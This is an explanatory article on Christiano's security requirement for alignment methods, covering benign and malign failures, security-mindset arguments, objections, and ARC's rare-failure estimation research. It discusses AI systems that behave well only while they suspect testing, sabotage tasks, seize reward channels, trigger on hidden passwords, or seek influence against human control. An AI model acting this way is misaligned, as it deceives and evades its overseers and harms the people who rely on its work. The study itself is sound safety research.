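# Christiano's security requirement: AI alignment methods that hold up under adversarial pressure

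## What the security requirement says and why Christiano set it

An AI alignment method is a way of building or training an AI system so that it tries to do what its developers or users intend. A method meets the security requirement if it works acceptably even when an adversary influences the conditions in which the system runs, and if researchers can show this by argument and analysis. Paul Christiano proposed this standard in a blog post, *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, on 6 February 2017.

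Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their outputs. He is now executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he founded. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

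In the 2017 post, Christiano wanted alignment methods to be secure, competitive and scalable. A competitive method adds very little cost or restriction compared with the best AI that developers could build if they ignored alignment. A scalable method keeps working as the underlying learning systems become much more powerful. He did not claim that these demands were new, and he said he would rather readers argue against the strong versions than quietly accept weaker ones.

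### The security passage

Christiano begins his short passage on security with ordinary software. Many programs work "well enough" most of the time, and their developers often learn this by running them. That knowledge stops being reliable when there is an adversary, because an adversary looks for the cases nobody tried.

Christiano left open whether trial and observation is a good way to build AI, but he thought it was a bad way to do alignment research "right now". He argued that researchers should instead look for solutions that would hold in "the least convenient world", where nature itself behaves like an adversary. Observation can help show that a solution would hold there, but argument and analysis are also needed.

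Suppose an engineering firm uses an AI assistant that reads project files and produces drawings of parts. Let L(x) be the harm the assistant does on file x, and let D be the distribution of its training files. Its average-case performance is the expected value of L(x) when x is drawn from D, and its worst-case performance is the maximum of L(x) over all possible files. Ordinary machine learning reduces the average harm, but as Christiano pointed out, the resulting model can still behave arbitrarily badly on inputs from outside the training distribution and on a small part of the distribution itself.

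If the firm tests its assistant on 10,000 files drawn at random from D and none causes a disaster, it can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 files from D would cause one. That may be enough for an ordinary customer, but it gives little protection against an attacker who chooses the file, because the attacker needs only one bad file and can send it every day. Further testing can lower the bound but not to zero, and the bound doesn't cover files from outside D.

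Machine-learning systems do have such inputs. Researchers call an input that someone has chosen or altered to make a model misbehave an adversarial example. In well-known early cases, image classifiers named the wrong object after someone changed a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Many people in AI safety expected this weakness to fade as systems became more capable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, gives reasons to doubt this, noting that attackers could exploit both superhuman game-playing systems and language models, which were weaker but more general. Worst-case robustness might therefore keep lagging behind average-case ability, though this is an extrapolation from the systems of 2023.

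### What Christiano did not ask for

Christiano acknowledged in the same passage that literally demanding good performance on every possible input is hopeless, because AI systems "obviously won't work well in the worst case". He thought it reasonable to hope only that a system will never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people.

Even this hope applies only while people keep physical control of the computing hardware and of the training process. If a thief copies the firm's assistant and retrains it to ruin designs, that does not show the alignment method was insecure, because the thief has taken over the hardware and training that the method relied on. Christiano ended his list of conditions with "etc.", so the exact boundary is uncertain. For instance, someone who slips a few poisoned examples into the training data controls a small part of the training process, and it is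 unclear from the 2017 wording whether the method should withstand that.

A year later, in February 2018, Christiano named these two kinds of failure benign and malign. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it is not equipped to handle and performs poorly. In a malign failure, it still acts competently, but toward a goal that nobody intended.

Suppose the engineering assistant opens a corrupted project file with a garbled table of loads. If it misreads the table and draws a bracket that is too thin, the failure is benign, even if the bracket breaks and kills someone. If the file instead leads the assistant to work out which weld the inspectors will skip and then weaken that weld, the failure is malign. Neither the amount of damage nor the motive of whoever corrupted the file determines which kind of failure it is. Even if a competitor garbled the table to get that thin bracket,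 the assistant has only made a mistake. Christiano expressly counted erratic behaviour that serves an outside attacker as benign.

This fits Christiano's definition of alignment. In Filan (2021), a podcast interview, he described an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operators want. Such an AI can still make mistakes, so it could have drawn the thin bracket, but it would not have sabotaged the weld.

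Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. He compared them to ordinary weaknesses in physical or computer security, which create opportunities for destructive conflict but don't systematically push outcomes away from human values. Benign failures could still be catastrophic when the stakes are high, as human incompetence can be. Malign failures systematically push outcomes toward whatever goals AI systems tend to pursue when they go wrong, so they are dangerous even without some other destructive technology.

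He also considered malign failures less likely, and thought researchers might be able to rule them out entirely. Part of his reasoning was that sabotage takes skill. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network step by step to improve its score, can build skill only into parts of the network that do something during training. A garbled file can easily make the assistant draw nonsense, but to make it a capable saboteur, the file would have to redirect abilities the assistant already used on the training examples, where researchers at least have a chance of finding them. Christiano warned that this argument is subtle and easy to get wrong.

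The line between the two kinds of failure is also less clear than in the examples of the bracket and the weld. Christiano's own counterexample is a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly off, the search will find the places where it is off. An engineering assistant that slightly misjudges what the client will accept, and searches very thoroughly for the cheapest design, could end up working against the client without anything resembling malice. Christiano hoped to sharpen the distinction by aiming for corrigible systems, which leave people able to correct them, but he called that hope highly speculative.

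### Why he set the bar there

Christiano's first reason is that the future of AI is hard to foresee, so researchers can easily be too optimistic about whether a proposed method will work. They are less likely to make this mistake when they have to argue for why it works. He thought that research done well before its results are needed should generally be held to a clear standard, even when the future is uncertain. He defended competitiveness and scalability for the same reason.

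This first reason would hold even if no one ever attacked an AI system, because imagining a hostile world is a way to keep research rigorous. It does not show that a method that falls short of the standard will fail in practice. Christiano granted that the requirements might be impossible to meet, though in 2017 he saw no fundamental obstruction. If they were impossible, he thought a detailed understanding of why would still be valuable. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, later objected that people could work towards the standard for years without either meeting it or learning that they cannot.

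Christiano's second reason was that he thought it quite likely that powerful AI would arrive during or after a period of acceleration, which would undermine the usual way of fixing technology. People are used to technology that changes slowly compared with human judgement and planning, so they build something, watch it go wrong, and repair the design.

In September 2026, Christiano wrote in his *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* that AI systems might fully automate AI research within several months to several years. Six months after that, he wrote, the field could have made more algorithmic progress than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the following year and 15 per cent over three years, and stressed that these were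 subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. If progress is anything like this fast, an engineering firm that plans to find its AI assistant's flaws during use will be studying a system that its supplier has already replaced several times.

The remaining reason is that real attackers exist. Insecure software is tolerable when machines handle modest sums of money under close human oversight, but not when they have the main responsibility for enforcing the law. Christiano worried less about human attackers than about a future in which launching an attack takes only money, which attackers can earn by carrying out attacks. Today a criminal group also needs skilled people, who are scarce. If it could buy that skill as computing time, each successful theft would pay for the next. Christiano added that if almost all software uses machine learning, and machine learning is insecure, then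 writing any secure software becomes hard.

This last argument applies to more failures than the requirement rules out. Someone who tricks the engineering assistant into sending out confidential drawings exploits a benign failure, which Christiano was prepared to accept. An alignment method could satisfy the narrow version of his standard, in which the system never tries to hurt anyone, and leave the world's software as easy to steal from as it was before. The 2017 post does not separate the demand to rule out malign failure from the demand for robustness in general. The threat of attackers is a strong reason to make machine learning robust in general, but the case for ruling out malign failure in particular needs further argument.

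### Where the pressure comes from

Some of that help comes from defining "adversary" more broadly. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues for distinguishing the different reasons people think about worst cases, and Christiano describes at least three kinds of pressure that could bring out a system's worst behaviour.

Hostile inputs are the most familiar kind of adversarial pressure. For example, someone might write a project file to make an AI assistant misbehave. Christiano's 2017 passage on security covers this case directly, since it mentions both bad inputs and attackers.

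The passage also covers hostile environments, and its remark about nature extends it to ones that are merely unlucky. Earlier in the same post, Christiano explained why we should expect such bad luck. Deploying machine-learning systems changes the world in ways that developers can hardly simulate during training. The systems also share one world, so a single change can make many of them fail together, even without an attacker. For example, if a large supplier switched its files from inches to millimetres overnight, every assistant that had learned the old convention might produce wrong drawings on the same morning.

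The system's own optimization is a separate source of adversarial pressure, which the security passage does not mention. Training selects whatever scores well, and that may differ from what the developers wanted. Elsewhere in the 2017 post, Christiano remarked that a sophisticated agent can "game" simple stand-ins for human goals, and he mentioned in a parenthesis the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is in a position to stop. The connection to security comes mainly from his other writing. In 2016 he argued that controlling AI systems and securing them are basically the same problem. In 2019, in a passage quoted in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, he wrote that when training searches among policies that understand the world well, a policy that seeks influence for itself would also score well, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. He did not know how often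 training would find such policies. He was less tentative in his 2026 statement, writing that training agents to maximize reward might motivate them to undermine human control, and that recent incidents suggest this is more than theoretical.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes all three pressures as gaps in adversarial training, the practice of searching for inputs on which a model fails and then training the model on them. Users may come across inputs that the developers never considered, or they may deliberately search for inputs that cause failures, with more resources than the developers had. The AI may also avoid acting catastrophically whenever it suspects that it is in training.

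This last possibility is the hardest one for the engineering firm to deal with. Suppose the assistant has learned that test files always carry a certain header, and the corrupted file has lost it. Until then, an assistant that would sabotage the weld could have produced the same drawings and the same perfect test record as one that never would.

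## The argument from computer security, and the objections to it

People who secure computers have long dealt with flaws that ordinary testing misses, and Christiano drew on their experience before he wrote down his requirement. In 2016 he argued that the difficulties of controlling AI would probably show up first as security problems, and that security was the best familiar model for how to think about them. Combined with what others wrote over the next three years, the argument runs roughly as follows:

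1. A flaw that typical inputs almost never trigger becomes a likely cause of harm once something searches for it.
2. Advanced AI brings such search with it, from outside a system and from within.
3. Developers who test a system and patch what they find will miss flaws that a stronger search can reach, and some of those flaws could do damage that nobody can undo.
4. Researchers therefore need an argument that an alignment method lacks such flaws, and a good test record cannot take its place.

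### How search turns rare flaws into likely ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated the first premise in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist that MIRI published in November 2017. Suppose a program takes one kilobyte (8,000 bits) of input, and 10¹⁰⁰ of the 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ (roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰) possible inputs make it misbehave. A random input then has a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of causing a failure. At a billion random inputs per second, the average wait for a failure is about 10²²⁹¹ seconds, compared with about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds for the age of the universe.

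An attacker who understands a program can work out which input will break it. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, gives the example of a programmer who forgets to check the length of an input. The attacker sends a string so long that it overwrites the stored address of the code the program will run next, and the program then runs code the attacker chose. Yudkowsky's security professional adds that the optimization matters more than the adversary. Any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designer never imagined, whether or not anyone intends harm.

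Outsiders' search for flaws is already plentiful. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) described a "deluge" of software vulnerabilities that AI models were finding and exploiting. These are flaws in ordinary code, so they support the premise about search but don't show how easily the same models could turn another AI malign.

*AI safety mindset*, an Arbital page that Yudkowsky edited with others, illustrates search from within using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI picks whatever actions will maximize the number arriving on its reward channel. Hutter imagined that its creators would control that channel and so train the agent to please them. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI could get a higher number by seizing the channel. AIXI's own search for reward leads to this failure, without any outside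 attacker. But no computer can run AIXI, and trained networks need not pursue reward so single-mindedly, so the example shows that the danger is possible but not how common it is.

The third premise is about the limits of patching. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* compares developers to prison staff who put prisoners to work. If the staff start watching office block 17, they get better work there, but prisoners who planned to tunnel under it can dig under block 18 instead. Similarly, a developer who can see more of what a network is doing may get more useful work from it while the dangerous part moves somewhere the developer can't yet read.

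Arbital puts the difference between security and ordinary engineering in logical terms. A bridge builder needs to show that there exists a design d that stands up. A security engineer needs to show that there exists a design d such that every attack within the opponent's reach fails against d. Each failed attack is some evidence for the second claim, but no number of them proves it.

Most software doesn't need to meet that second standard. Yudkowsky's security professional accepts that if a product can't destroy anything important when it fails, fixing bugs as they appear is probably a better use of money. So the argument applies only where a single failure could be irreparable. For AI, that depends on how powerful the system is and how quickly people could intervene.

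### Ordinary paranoia and the security mindset

In *The Security Mindset* (2008), Schneier recalled opening an ant farm with a friend. The box held a card to send to the company, which would then mail live ants to the address on it. The friend was surprised that ants could come by mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to anyone he named. He wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset means thinking about how to make them fail. One of his readers objected that good engineers think about failure too. Another answered that engineers mostly study failures that nobody intends, such as those caused by floods and lightning strikes.

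Yudkowsky called imagining attacks "ordinary paranoia" and thought it was only the easier half of the skill. In his example, an ordinary paranoid hides a file of passwords, then encrypts it, then hides the key somewhere else. But anyone who finds a way to read the whole disk gets both the file and the key. Seven hidden keys would be little better than two, because one bug could expose them all.

The better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file cannot log in with the hashes, so the defence no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the disk. Yudkowsky's professional would also protect the disk, but only as a second line of defence. The core of the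 defence should be a "simple, solid story" about why the system is secure.

At the engineering firm, an ordinary paranoid might keep the inspection schedule away from the AI assistant so it can't work out which weld the inspectors will skip. Yudkowsky would advise building an assistant that never looks for such a weld, since he wrote that an AI should never run a search that would hurt people if it found something. The password hash shows what a good security argument looks like, but it doesn't show that anyone can find one for a trained neural network.

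Such an argument does not have to be a proof. Arbital's example is RSA, a widely used encryption system that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard for ordinary computers, but there are mathematical reasons to think it is. The designers of Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, had a weaker kind of reason to trust their system, which was the enormous number of possible letter substitutions. But a part they had added to scramble the message further kept the machine from ever encoding a letter as itself, which helped the codebreakers.

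### Attackers smarter than the defenders

In a reply to Christiano's 2016 post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, said he hoped AI control would not literally require robustness to adversarial inputs. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system: prove it secure, or find its holes before attackers do. The second fails against attackers even slightly smarter than the defenders, because they will find holes the defenders missed.

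Christiano answered that he would be happy with a system that withstands any attacker no smarter than the best AI that could be built with the available computing resources. Something far more powerful could break into the building, so no software defence would help. Ordinary security holes are troubling because an attacker can exploit them without being much smarter than the defender.

Dai doubted that this made the problem easier. It is hard to define "no smarter than the best AI" precisely enough to use in a proof. If developers instead rely on a red team (people or programs that try to find failures before others do), another equally powerful AI might find kinds of failure that the red team cannot. Human judges would also have to tell the red team which failures count as catastrophic, and the judges may not recognize some catastrophes.

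Christiano said he had nothing close to a solution, but he thought there was a plausible approach. He suggested measuring how rare bad inputs are by how hard it is to find one. A system is secure at level C if it behaves acceptably with probability at least 1 − ε, for some very small ε, on an input from any process that generates inputs using at most C units of computing. He hoped to raise C step by step, but conceded that his method would not repair flaws introduced by the learning process.

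So limiting the adversary makes the requirement coherent but leaves open how to meet it. Dai's objection is strongest against defences that depend on finding holes before the attacker does, and weaker against a defence like the password hash. Yudkowsky's professional says that if a system has no way of misbehaving, it doesn't matter if the attacker has an IQ of 160 and the defender 140. But a cleverer attacker might still find a mistake in the argument that the system can't misbehave.

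### Failures that only the AI can trigger

Another commenter on the 2016 post agreed that many control problems would appear first as security problems, but doubted that this held in general. For example, an AI might fail only when its input contains a certain password, which the AI may have access to when outside attackers do not. If the password were a random string of 128 bits, an attacker making a billion guesses a second would need about 5 × 10²¹ years on average to guess it.

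Some triggers are hard to produce even for someone who knows what they are. The commenter's example was an AI that fails when it sees a hash collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. Nobody can find a collision for a good hash function today, but someone might later, and the AI would in effect have chosen when to fail. The commenter also pointed out that if one AI became very powerful very quickly, it could manipulate its overseers before any outside attacker had shown that they could be manipulated.

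These examples count against Christiano's forecast that attackers will expose the problems first, but not against his requirement, which covers any situation that an adversary selects, including one that the AI selects for itself. If anything, they strengthen the case for argument and analysis, because an engineering firm that hired the best hackers to attack its assistant would learn almost nothing about a failure that only a 128-bit password triggers.

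### Whether training has an adversary

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that the comparison with security doesn't hold for the part of alignment that involves training AI to have good values, because normally no intelligence is looking for flaws in the training technique. A security defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. Pope argued that gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat a training technique, so one that produces an AI with good values 99 per cent of the time is close to a full solution.

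He also thought that intuitions from security apply poorly to machine learning. Developers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model, or double its size and change nothing else, and it will usually still work. Someone who swapped the steps of an encryption protocol would get nonsense or a serious security hole. The language model examples are good evidence that neural networks tolerate such changes on typical inputs, but they provide little evidence about the worst input, which is what the dispute is about.

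Pope granted that users attack models once they are deployed, but noted that the pressure comes from the users and that ChatGPT does not try to jailbreak itself. He added that every human has some breaking point, such as extreme pain or exhaustion, and we don't call all humans misaligned for that reason. He argued that alignment depends on whether a person or an AI steers towards such situations or away from them. Christiano also tolerated benign failures, so the two positions are closer than they look. But Christiano hoped to rule out malign failures on every input, and an AI that wants to avoid bad inputs can avoid only the ones it foresees.

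A reader replied that training is a search through possible programs for one that scores well, and that the AI it produces may be an intelligent opponent even though gradient descent is not. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would call for a security mindset, but they still disagreed about how often training produces one. The reader thought that an aligned AI was a narrow target, which most choices of training objective and data would miss. Pope thought that large pretrained models had already made enormous progress in working out what people intend from limited instructions. This disagreement is about how training behaves, so more thought about security cannot settle it.

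Search during training can also do harm without any hostile mind. Developers often train one network to score well on a second network's predictions of what people would approve of. This risks the problem in Christiano's example, where a search exploits errors in predicted preferences. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* predicts that exploitable models will cause many kinds of alignment proposals to fail.

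The risk implied by Pope's figure of 99 per cent also depends on how often developers use the technique. If they use it in 100 training runs and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one misaligned AI is about 63 per cent. Whether that would be a disaster depends on what one misaligned AI could do in a world with 99 aligned ones.

### Settling for a very low failure rate

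Rohin Shah made a more modest proposal in the comments on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. He argued that nobody needs to be secure against powerful adversarial optimization if it never arises. Developers might build slightly smarter systems using methods that work at that level, then have those systems help design their successors, and so on. They would still need great confidence in whatever detects an AI turning against them, because a chance failure could create an adversary that is hard to correct. Shah concluded that developers need very low failure rates in conditions where no adversary is present.

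Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid ever building a powerful adversary, but thinks most of the difficulty lies there and wouldn't base a safety plan on the assumption that it is easy. Shah said he had understood that, and that a plan without the assumption would be better if it took no extra time or effort. But he expected it to take much more of both, and whether the field had them to spare was an open question. His position assumed that AI would improve gradually, and he expected to be much less optimistic if he became convinced that it would improve suddenly.

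A few months earlier, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019, Shah guessed there was about a 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by optimizing against people, even without extra work by those most concerned about the long-term future. He called the number extremely rough, and it still leaves up to a one in ten chance of extinction this way.

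A low failure rate is also hard to establish by testing. Suppose AI systems carry out ten billion tasks, and people want at most a 1 per cent chance that any task creates an adversary. The failure rate then has to be about one in a trillion per task. By the same statistics as for the firm's 10,000 test files, developers would need about three trillion random tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low, and the tests would have to resemble real use. In practice, they would need an argument that the rate is low. Shah's proposal therefore relaxes Christiano's requirement but still requires analysis.

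### Whether the standard is worth its cost

Shah's other objection is that researchers could work for years without either meeting the standard or showing that it can't be met. This objection is strongest if the AI systems people actually build turn out to be robust enough never to fail catastrophically, because most of that work would then have been useless. Shah was pessimistic that conceptual thinking would reveal whether the standard is impossible, but he held this view loosely because such thinking had sometimes been very important.

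In 2017 Christiano had defended aiming high because it is very hard to say in advance what is possible. He saw a significant chance that the goals were feasible or "almost possible", meaning that researchers would need to weaken them only slightly. He argued that even learning they were impossible would help people build institutions to cope with AI that they could not fully align. This defense covers the cases in which researchers succeed or find a clear obstacle, but not the case that worried Shah, in which they do neither.

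Schneier himself criticized worst-case reasoning in a column about terrorism and public policy, *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010). He complained that people imagine the worst outcome and then act as if it were certain. They consider the possible harms of an action but not its benefits, and they demand that anyone proposing it prove the worst outcome impossible. The same reasoning can support opposite conclusions. For example, a nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it the country might run short of power and collapse into anarchy.

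The complaint about proof could apply to Christiano's requirement if governments used it to decide which AI systems to allow. But Christiano used it to choose research goals, where it mainly takes up researchers' time, and he did not treat the worst case as likely. Schneier also wrote in the same column that people who propose a change should have to justify it over the status quo, which would put some of the burden on AI developers.

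His point that security slows development and limits what a system can do is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky's security professional estimates that building a new kind of system securely takes at least 50 per cent longer or two years longer, whichever is less, and calls this a very optimistic lower bound. She adds that OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, can't do a tenth of what the more popular Ubuntu does. These are a fictional character's figures, but the trade-off is real, and it is hard to reconcile with Christiano's other demand that alignment should add very little overhead.

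Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, guessed that there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, so that the field needs new ones. A reader objected that today's models are not aligned to begin with. Christiano explained that by "break down" he meant that nobody could use the methods to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He also thought that developers might apply methods that work in principle too poorly to prevent a takeover, and he regarded this as one of the main arguments against spending time on a project like ARC's.

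On these numbers, Shah is probably right that the field can manage without a fundamentally new method. The reason to work on one anyway is to have a backup. If existing methods fail, Christiano expects people to have months or years to find another approach, probably not decades, and to spend much of that time dealing with emergencies. A 20 to 30 per cent chance of that justifies preparing now, but it doesn't justify devoting the whole field to the task, and Christiano doesn't propose this. He wrote that he had underrated scientific understanding in 2016, and that it should now make up the large majority of alignment work.

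He gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also thought that if ARC's approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, because the approach is specific enough to be proved wrong. This partly addresses Shah's worry about wasted years, which the 2017 defence had left unanswered.

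## Mathematical attempts to rule out rare failures

ARC's work is part of a longer effort to get evidence about failures too rare for testing to reveal. Suppose a system fails on each use with probability p, independently of its other uses. The chance that n tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests, at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 3/n for large n. So after a million clean tests, developers can be 95 per cent confident only that the system fails less than about 3 times in a million. If people use it a billion times a day, that still allows about 3,000 failures daily. The bound no longer holds if an adversary picks the inputs.

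A clean record also gives almost no information about how far the true failure rate is below the bound. In *Low Probability Estimation*, an essay critical of ARC's programme, a former ARC researcher illustrates this with 10,000 tests. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses would pass all of them about 90 per cent of the time, and one that fails once in a trillion would almost always pass.

### Christiano's techniques from 2018

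In February 2018 Christiano set out three ways to do better than random testing. He sought to prevent only malign failures, and he hoped for an overseer smart enough to recognise such a failure when shown one. The task is then to find a model that never produces an output the overseer would call catastrophic.

Adversarial training is limited because its search can miss failures. In Christiano's example, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year is a little under 2²⁵ seconds, so a year of searching reaches the 24th failure. Because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a thousand times more searching finds only about ten more. If failures turn up at the same rate in ordinary use, a billion copies of the system working for a year would run into about 30 that the developers never saw. Christiano thought some such gap was inevitable because the world is far more complex than any training procedure.

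Verification means proving that no input in a given set makes a system violate a stated property. Christiano saw two obstacles: proofs about large networks are hard to find, and nobody can write down a formal property that means "not catastrophic". He thought proofs might become manageable if developers trained the model to be easy to verify and tried to prove only a property that it satisfies by a comfortable margin. He suggested replacing the written property with a slow, trusted model of the overseer. Verification could then extend the slow model's reliability to a fast one, but someone would still have to make the slow model trustworthy.

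Christiano also considered doing without a written property. The most direct way to prove that a model has no bad inputs is to check every input, but there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible one-kilobyte inputs. A proof can be much shorter if it rules out a larger class that is easier to describe. For example, one can show that no whole number solves an equation by showing that no real number does. Christiano hoped to let the adversary search such a larger class of imaginary attacks, and to extend the overseer's judgement to cover them.

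The third technique was to look inside the model for the abilities that a malign failure would have to redirect. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans always solve them, but an alien who could read their thoughts might learn that they do so only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would behave very differently if they saw a way to escape. If developers keep training away the bad motives they find this way, the ones that survive may be those they can't recognise. Christiano advised anyone who found even one bad motive, and had doubts about their methods, to treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

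Shah replied that adversarial training might meet the standard, but it would be very hard to know whether it had. That would take a strong argument that the search had found every problem, and he saw no reason to expect such an argument. He thought tools for looking inside a model would add safety but not guarantee it, since they might not reveal every failure in a form people understand. He expected a guarantee from verification to require orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and even more in complex environments. Christiano answered that the increase might be modest if the property is easy to satisfy and the skill being trained is hard to learn.

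Neither of them had measurements to settle the question of cost. But Shah's point about knowledge doesn't depend on cost, and it bears directly on a requirement that researchers show their method is secure.

Christiano's plan for making bad inputs ever harder to find, which he called robustness or security amplification, faced the same difficulty. Each round would use copies of a system to build a slower one that is, say, twice as hard to attack, and then train a fast system to imitate it. Forty rounds would make an attack about a trillion times harder. He proposed gaining each factor of two by splitting the input among many copies so that no copy sees the whole. If a certain phrase makes the system fail, an attacker can't just send that phrase and has to steer the copies into producing it themselves. Christiano later conceded that this splitting can't work on its own. He also expected that,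 even if it did work, it would be hard to tell whether the system had become more secure.

### Estimating how likely a failure is without finding one

ARC is trying to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without having to find an input that causes one. Let M be the model, D a distribution of inputs, and C a catastrophe detector, which labels an output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. ARC wants to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D. For the engineering assistant, x is a project file and M(x) is the design it proposes.

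The Alignment Research Center suggested that D could be a red team, treated as a random source of inputs, instead of ordinary use. Developers would then estimate how likely the red team is to succeed, even if it never has. An AI that hides its aims during testing would occasionally mistake a test for real use. Those mistakes might be too rare to observe, but they would still make a catastrophe far more likely than with an honest model, because complex sabotage rarely happens by accident. Developers could then adjust D to raise the estimated probability of catastrophe while training M to lower it.

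The Alignment Research Center's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* illustrates how such an estimate could cover probabilities too small to measure by sampling. Suppose C flags an output only if three conditions all hold, and each holds with probability 10⁻⁶. If they are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing this happen once would take about 10¹⁸ random samples. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about a million samples each, or 3 million in all.

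But if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Someone checking the samples might notice a complete overlap, but a partial one is easy to miss. If the second and third conditions accompany the first only one time in a thousand, the true probability is 10⁻⁹, still a billion times the estimate, and 3 million samples would probably contain no case of all three. So the estimate is reliable only if the explanation of how the conditions are related is correct.

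Sometimes the model does not contain the relation. *Low Probability Estimation* gives the example of an AI that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each extreme occurs in 2 of 10,000 samples, so if the three were independent, they would coincide in about 8 of a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also be more likely to write untrue ones, and nobody can learn this from the model's weights if the model never learned it.

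Relations between values inside a network can also be hard to track. ARC's early methods estimated the distribution of values in one layer, used that to estimate the next layer, and so on to the output. ARC described a two-layer network on which this approach fails. The first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input. The second computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers agree, which they always do. A method that treats the answers as independent coin flips estimates the chance of agreement at one half, because it doesn't account for both layers doing the same calculation.

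### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted the matching sampling principle as a standard for judging its estimates. The principle is a conjecture that for anything one can estimate by running a network on random inputs, reasoning from the network's structure can give an estimate at least as good with the same amount of computing. The estimator may use an explanation of that structure, as long as the explanation is not much larger than the network. An algorithm reads the explanation, so people don't need to understand it.

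Let μ be the network's true average output and σ² the variance of its output over random inputs. Averaging 1/ε² random samples gives an expected squared error of ε²σ². The principle calls for an estimate G that takes about as much computing as those samples and satisfies

(G − μ)² ≤ ε²σ².

An explanation could meet this bound by just stating the answer. To prevent that, ARC gives the network a context c as a second input, which changes the question. The bound then has to hold on average over randomly chosen contexts, and a short explanation can't list the answers for all of them.

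ARC also requires the estimate to be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this term, but it roughly means that the estimator must not assume untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose the estimator's explanation suggests an average output of 0, and it tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. It should then estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, whereas ordinary sampling would give 1. To conclude that the average is 1, the estimator needs a reason why the other inputs should also give 1.

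Matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough to detect rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸ and the budget is a million samples, then ε is 10⁻³ and the variance is about 10⁻¹⁸. The bound therefore allows an error of 10⁻¹², a million times the probability itself, so an estimator that returned zero would satisfy it. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit. This is a further conjecture, and most of ARC's results so far concern networks without such structure.

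### Results on random and trained networks

In 2024 ARC reported that its methods had not beaten importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the rare event is more common and then reweights the results to correct for the change. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, described the experiments in a talk, *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025). He and a colleague used small language models with one to four layers. They tried to estimate how often a model would rank a particular word first, for words with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using about as much computing as 100,000 runs of the model.

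The best method based on the model's internals did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. It used only the model's last layer, so the experiments are weak evidence of what a fuller understanding of the network could achieve.

ARC then went back to simpler problems, including networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons, basic networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Their method starts from the mean and variance of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network. It also tracks higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a bell curve.

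For a network n units wide, they proved that their method can reach a squared error of order ε² in about n/ε² steps, compared with n²/ε² for sampling, so its advantage grows in proportion to the width. The proof assumes random weights, a fixed number of layers, a sufficiently small target error, and units that apply polynomial functions.

In tests on networks 256 units wide, Wu and colleagues' method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

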